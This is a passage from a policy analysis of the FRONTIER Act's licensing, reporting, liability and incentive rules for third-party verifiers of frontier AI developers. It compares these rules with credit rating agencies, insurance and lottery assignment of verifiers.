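To get a license, an applicant must send the Under Secretary a plan that describes its tests, its procedure for correcting problems, its staff's qualifications and how it will keep up with new technology. The Under Secretary must find that every part of the plan is adequate and that the applicant is independent of the AI industry. Verifiers must also report where their money comes from.

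The independence condition is harder to satisfy than it looks, because all of a verifier's clients for this work would be large AI developers. If six companies needed a verifier and a firm served two of them equally, each would provide half of its income from this work. The bill bans fees that depend on the result, but only for compliance auditors. The Under Secretary should use the conflict-of-interest rules for verifiers to apply the same ban to them.

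A detailed plan rewards preparation, but it might also discourage verifiers from changing their methods. A verifier that invents a better test after getting its license may hesitate to use it if the test isn't in the plan. The bill limits this risk, because a verifier loses its license for departing from the plan only if the departure materially impairs its work.

#### Reporting every six months

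A verifier must report at least every six months to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time. The developer therefore can't ask for changes to the final report before the government sees it, although it could still lobby the verifier during the work. The report must describe any limits on what the verifier could see, which gives developers a reason to cooperate.

The developer then has 14 days to tell the verifier how it will respond, and the verifier has seven days to give an opinion on whether the response is adequate. If the verifier concludes that new information undermines an earlier finding, it must report this within seven days. The public gets a redacted version, but officials can demand the full report and the supporting materials, which developers and verifiers must keep for five years. Illinois gives its officials no explicit right to an unredacted report.

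The Under Secretary can also order an extra assessment to "reproduce or validate" earlier findings, and the text seems to let the Under Secretary assign it to a different verifier. If the Under Secretary did this for a random sample of assessments, the checks would work much like the back-checks in Gujarat. But the bill leaves this to the Under Secretary's discretion, so a busy or friendly official might never order one.

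#### Warning the government within 72 hours

A verifier that determines a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk must tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary can then suspend the model's development, release or internal use, initially for up to 45 days.

The 72 hours begin when the verifier makes its determination, not when it first sees evidence of danger. If a suspension cost the developer $50 million a day, a 45-day suspension would cost $2.25 billion, and the verifier would probably lose the client. The verifier would therefore have a strong reason to keep asking for more tests before reaching a conclusion. A second deadline would help, such as a duty to notify the Secretary of a serious unresolved concern after a week.

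#### Losing a license

The Under Secretary must revoke a verifier's license if its plan was materially misleading, its independence is compromised, its methods are obsolete or it breaks its obligations under the bill. A verifier also loses its license if models it verified fail to reach acceptable levels of risk mitigation.

The only defense to this last ground is that the verifier had identified the flaw and recommended adequate corrections, and the failure happened because the developer didn't make them. This may encourage verifiers to over-report to protect themselves. A verifier that lists 200 possible weaknesses is more likely to have mentioned the one that later causes a disaster than a verifier that lists only the five it considers serious. Officials who read the longer list might miss the serious ones.

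The defense has limits that make padding less useful. The verifier must also have recommended a correction that would have worked, so a vague warning isn't enough. If the verifier later said the developer's response was adequate, it would have trouble blaming the developer.

Verifiers also want to keep their clients, which pushes them the other way, toward favorable reports. A verifier could satisfy both pressures by listing many minor weaknesses under a favorable overall conclusion. To prevent this, the Under Secretary could require verifiers to rank their findings and estimate the probability that each will lead to serious harm. Officials could then compare those estimates with what happened across many reports.

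Officials may also be reluctant to revoke a license because the penalty is so severe. If there are only three verifiers and one loses its license, the other two may not have the capacity to take on its clients. The bill directs the Under Secretary to revoke licenses but doesn't mention fines for verifiers. A fine or a temporary ban on new clients would be a more credible threat for ordinary carelessness.

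#### Immunity from lawsuits

The bill protects verifiers from almost all lawsuits over catastrophic harm. Victims can sue only for death or serious physical injury, and only if they can show by clear and convincing evidence that the verifier's willful misconduct caused it. The bill takes its definition of willful misconduct from a law that protects makers of vaccines and other emergency medical products. If a model carried out a cyberattack that destroyed $5 billion of property without injuring anyone, the owners could not sue the verifier even if it had lied.

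This removes damages from L, the auditor's loss from a false pass in the inequality from the Gujarat section. Suppose a license is worth $50 million in future profits, $8 million of it from one client. A verifier that cares only about money will give that client a false pass if the chance of losing its license for doing so is below 16%. The chance could well be lower than that when the judgment is about a rare disaster.

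There is still a reasonable case for immunity. The bill defines a catastrophe much as Illinois does, so these lawsuits would follow very large disasters. A jury that knows a disaster occurred might find almost any assessment careless, and one verdict could bankrupt a firm that had done good work. Few firms would enter the market on those terms. Unlimited liability would also deter less than it seems to, since verifiers, like Gujarat's audit firms, can't pay more than they have.

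This argument does not require complete immunity for negligence. Congress could instead cap a verifier's liability at, say, ten times its yearly fee and require insurance for that amount. A verifier paid $5 million a year could then be liable for up to $50 million for a negligent assessment. Its insurer would pay the damages, and so would have a reason to ask how the verifier does its work.

#### Yearly reports on the market

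The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, would report every year on how many verifiers there are, whether they can meet demand and how independent they are. The reports wouldn't directly change verifiers' incentives, but they could reveal auditor shopping if the GAO counted how many developers change verifiers after a critical report and how many do so after a favorable one. European officials would find the same figures useful for platform audits, where X replaced an auditor that had criticized it, while Pornhub kept an auditor that had done the same.

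### Credit rating agencies and the hired referee

AI Frontiers argues that the main flaw in all these schemes is that developers would usually select and pay the organizations that certify them. Credit rating agencies are a close precedent. Bond sellers pay agencies such as Moody's and Standard & Poor's (S&P) to grade how likely investors are to be repaid. The US Securities and Exchange Commission began officially recognizing certain agencies in 1975, and many financial rules came to rely on their ratings. A high rating was therefore useful to a seller even if investors doubted it.

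The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which investigated the 2008 financial crisis for Congress, reported in 2011 that Moody's had given its top rating to an average of 30 mortgage-related securities every working day in 2006 and later downgraded 83% of them.

Many investors with their own money at stake also misjudged the housing market, so those downgrades don't prove that the agencies were favoring their clients. Evidence from the 1970s is more useful. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compares Moody's and S&P's ratings of the same bonds. Moody's began charging bond sellers in 1970, while S&P kept charging investors until 1974. In between, Moody's ratings were higher on average. When S&P also began charging sellers, its ratings rose and the gap disappeared.

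Becker and Milbourn's *How Did Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (2011) found that as Fitch, a third rating agency, gained market share, the two older agencies gave higher ratings and their ratings became worse at predicting defaults. This counts against the view, held by advocates of regulatory markets, that competition will improve private regulators. It might still do so if governments punish bad work reliably enough, but adding competitors won't be enough on its own.

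Ratings shopping, where a seller gets opinions from several agencies and uses the best one, only partly explains inflated credit ratings. *Rating Shopping or Catering?* (Griffin, Nickerson and Tang, 2013) examined securities built from bundles of debt and found that those with top ratings from both Moody's and S&P defaulted more often than those with only one, the opposite of what shopping alone would predict. It also found that agencies raised their ratings above what their own models implied when a competitor's assumptions were more lenient. A rule that stopped AI developers from trying out several verifiers would therefore not be enough, because verifiers can guess what result a client wants and provide it without being asked.

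The FRONTIER Act has some protections that investors lacked. The SEC had little power to supervise rating agencies until a 2006 law, whereas the Under Secretary could read a verifier's full reports and order a second assessment from the start. But a bad AI assessment may never become obvious, while a bad bond rating usually does within a few years, when the borrower stops paying. Losing one client would also hurt a verifier with only three much more than it would hurt Moody's.

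### A model of how to pay private regulators

In *Both Eyes Open* (2023), Bova, Di Stefano and Han studied how governments should reward private regulators. They used evolutionary game theory, which models how strategies spread when people copy the ones that succeed.

The government could pay regulators a bounty only when they catch a company behaving unsafely. But companies learn how careful each regulator is and adjust. A careful regulator's clients behave safely, so it catches nothing and earns no bounty. Bova and colleagues instead recommend "vigilant incentives," under which the government rewards a regulator unless it finds that the regulator missed unsafe behavior it should have detected.

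A simplified example with invented numbers shows the difference. Suppose careful work costs a verifier an extra $2 million, and developers cut corners only when their verifier is lax. The government offers either a $10 million bounty or a $6 million standard reward that a verifier loses if the government discovers a missed problem. A lax verifier catches no problems, and the government discovers half of the problems it misses.

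| Verifier | Expected result with a bounty | Expected result with vigilant incentives |
|---|---|---|
| Careful | −$2 million | $4 million |
| Lax | $0 | $3 million |

With a bounty, careful work loses money. With vigilant incentives, it pays as long as

chance of discovery × reward > cost of careful work

If the reward is $6 million, the chance of discovery has to be above one in three. If the chance is only one in ten, the reward has to be more than $20 million.

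The FRONTIER Act resembles the vigilant version of the model, because a verifier earns its fee whether or not it finds anything and can lose its license for missing a serious failure. However, the developer pays the fee and can withdraw it because the verifier found such a failure. The bill would be closer to the model if the government controlled the fee. Either way, the government needs some ability of its own to discover what verifiers miss, and advocates of private verification often start from the view that it lacks this ability.

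### Insurance instead of verification

AI Frontiers proposes replacing developer-paid verifiers with mandatory liability insurance. Unlike a lenient verifier, an insurer stands to lose its own money if it underestimates the risk. If it insures a developer for $1 billion and thinks the yearly chance of a disaster is 1% when it is really 3%, it charges about $20 million a year too little.

According to the Institute for Law & AI, insurers sometimes act like private regulators because lower risk lets them offer cheaper policies and win customers, and because preventing accidents saves them money once they have sold a policy. Car insurers, for example, support safety training and use devices that monitor driving.

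Car insurers have millions of accidents to learn from, though, while AI insurers have no comparable record of catastrophes. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank, says in *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* that insurers can't see which AI models their customers run or whether customers have the safety controls they describe. CSIS also notes that cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature and never developed a good way to verify customers' security. CSIS mostly describes companies that use AI, but an insurer would find it at least as hard to inspect a frontier developer.

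Insurers also have a financial stake only in losses up to the policy limit. If a disaster could cost $100 billion and the policy pays $1 billion, the insurer would bear only 1% of the loss. Having money at stake doesn't guarantee good judgment, either. The insurer AIG sold protection on mortgage securities before 2008 and needed a government rescue when those securities collapsed.

Trout (2024) proposes that the government insure AI developers against disasters. The largest developers would have to join, and each would pay a premium based on its risk. This would let the government influence developers' incentives without going through an insurance company. But the government would have to estimate each developer's risk, which is the same judgment that verifiers would make. Trout also concedes that the financial argument doesn't cover existential risks, because after such a disaster the government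 couldn't pay either.

Insurance and verification may work better together. If developers had to buy $1 billion of cover, and the insurer rather than the developer chose a licensed verifier, the verifier's future business would depend on a company that loses money when an assessment is too generous. This wouldn't deal with losses far above the limit, so the government would still need its power to order second assessments.

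### Letting the government assign verifiers

Another solution is to keep licensed verifiers but stop developers from choosing their own. In 2010 the US Senate voted for an amendment that would have had a board assign rating agencies to certain complex securities. The final law only required a study, and the SEC did not adopt the idea.

The evidence for assigning verifiers to developers, from the trial in Gujarat and the reform in Italy, is stronger than the evidence for insurance. But an administration could help or punish a frontier company by assigning it a friendly or hostile verifier. A lottery among the licensed verifiers would prevent this, provided enough of them had no ties to the company. The FRONTIER Act requires developers to "retain" a verifier, so a full lottery would need a change to the bill. Until then, the Under Secretary could assign verifiers at random for the extra assessments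 the bill already allows.

### Evaluators without a license

A third alternative is for Congress not to require licenses for verifiers. The FRONTIER Act already takes this approach with compliance auditors, who only have to demonstrate competence and have no financial interest in the developer. If an unlicensed verifier missed a serious danger, the Secretary could still impose an emergency order under the bill before a court reviewed it.

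There are fair arguments for unlicensed evaluators. Groups like METR already do useful work without a license, and a new group with a better method could start immediately. A licensing official could also abuse this power, for instance by refusing a license to a group that had criticized the administration. The FRONTIER Act's expert panels, which advise on issuing and revoking licenses, offer some protection against such abuse, but the Under Secretary doesn't have to follow their advice.

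Without licensing, nobody could remove a bad evaluator from the market. A developer could hire a firm that had missed serious problems at other companies. A public register might be a reasonable compromise. Any evaluator could join without prior approval by disclosing its funding, clients and methods, and the government could remove it for dishonesty. This would suit compliance audits, which mostly check facts. The case for licensing is stronger when evaluators judge whether a developer's safeguards are adequate, because such judgments leave much more room for leniency.

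### How much red tape the bill creates

Opponents of AI audits often object to the paperwork, and the FRONTIER Act would create a fair amount of it. In a year without incidents, one of the largest developers and its assessors would normally produce at least 17 documents:

- ten from two rounds of verification, each with a report, a response, an opinion, a follow-up report to the government and a public version
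- two from the compliance audit, counting the public version
- four quarterly summaries of risks from internal use
- one yearly disclosure statement

The developer would also publish a transparency report for every new or substantially modified model.

Verification would cost these companies little relative to their budgets. A developer that just meets the threshold spends about $3.3 billion a year on AI, so even $10 million for verification would be 0.3% of that. The demands on its safety staff could matter more, because the people who answer a verifier's questions would often otherwise be fixing problems.

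Delay is less of a concern than it was for European medical devices. A developer doesn't need its verifier's approval before it releases a model, so a slow verifier wouldn't hold up the release. The duty to hire a verifier also begins only a year after the Under Secretary licenses the first one able to take a client. Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, calls the bill "light-touch" and praises it for leaving most of the industry alone. Americans for Responsible Innovation, however, worries that a developer can release a model while its verifier still has doubts.

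The largest developers need a compliance audit of whether they follow their frameworks, which looks unnecessary because their verifiers also have to reach a conclusion on that question. For these companies, Congress could replace the audit with a second verifier's recheck of a few important findings. That would cost developers about the same and make it riskier for the first verifier to be lenient.
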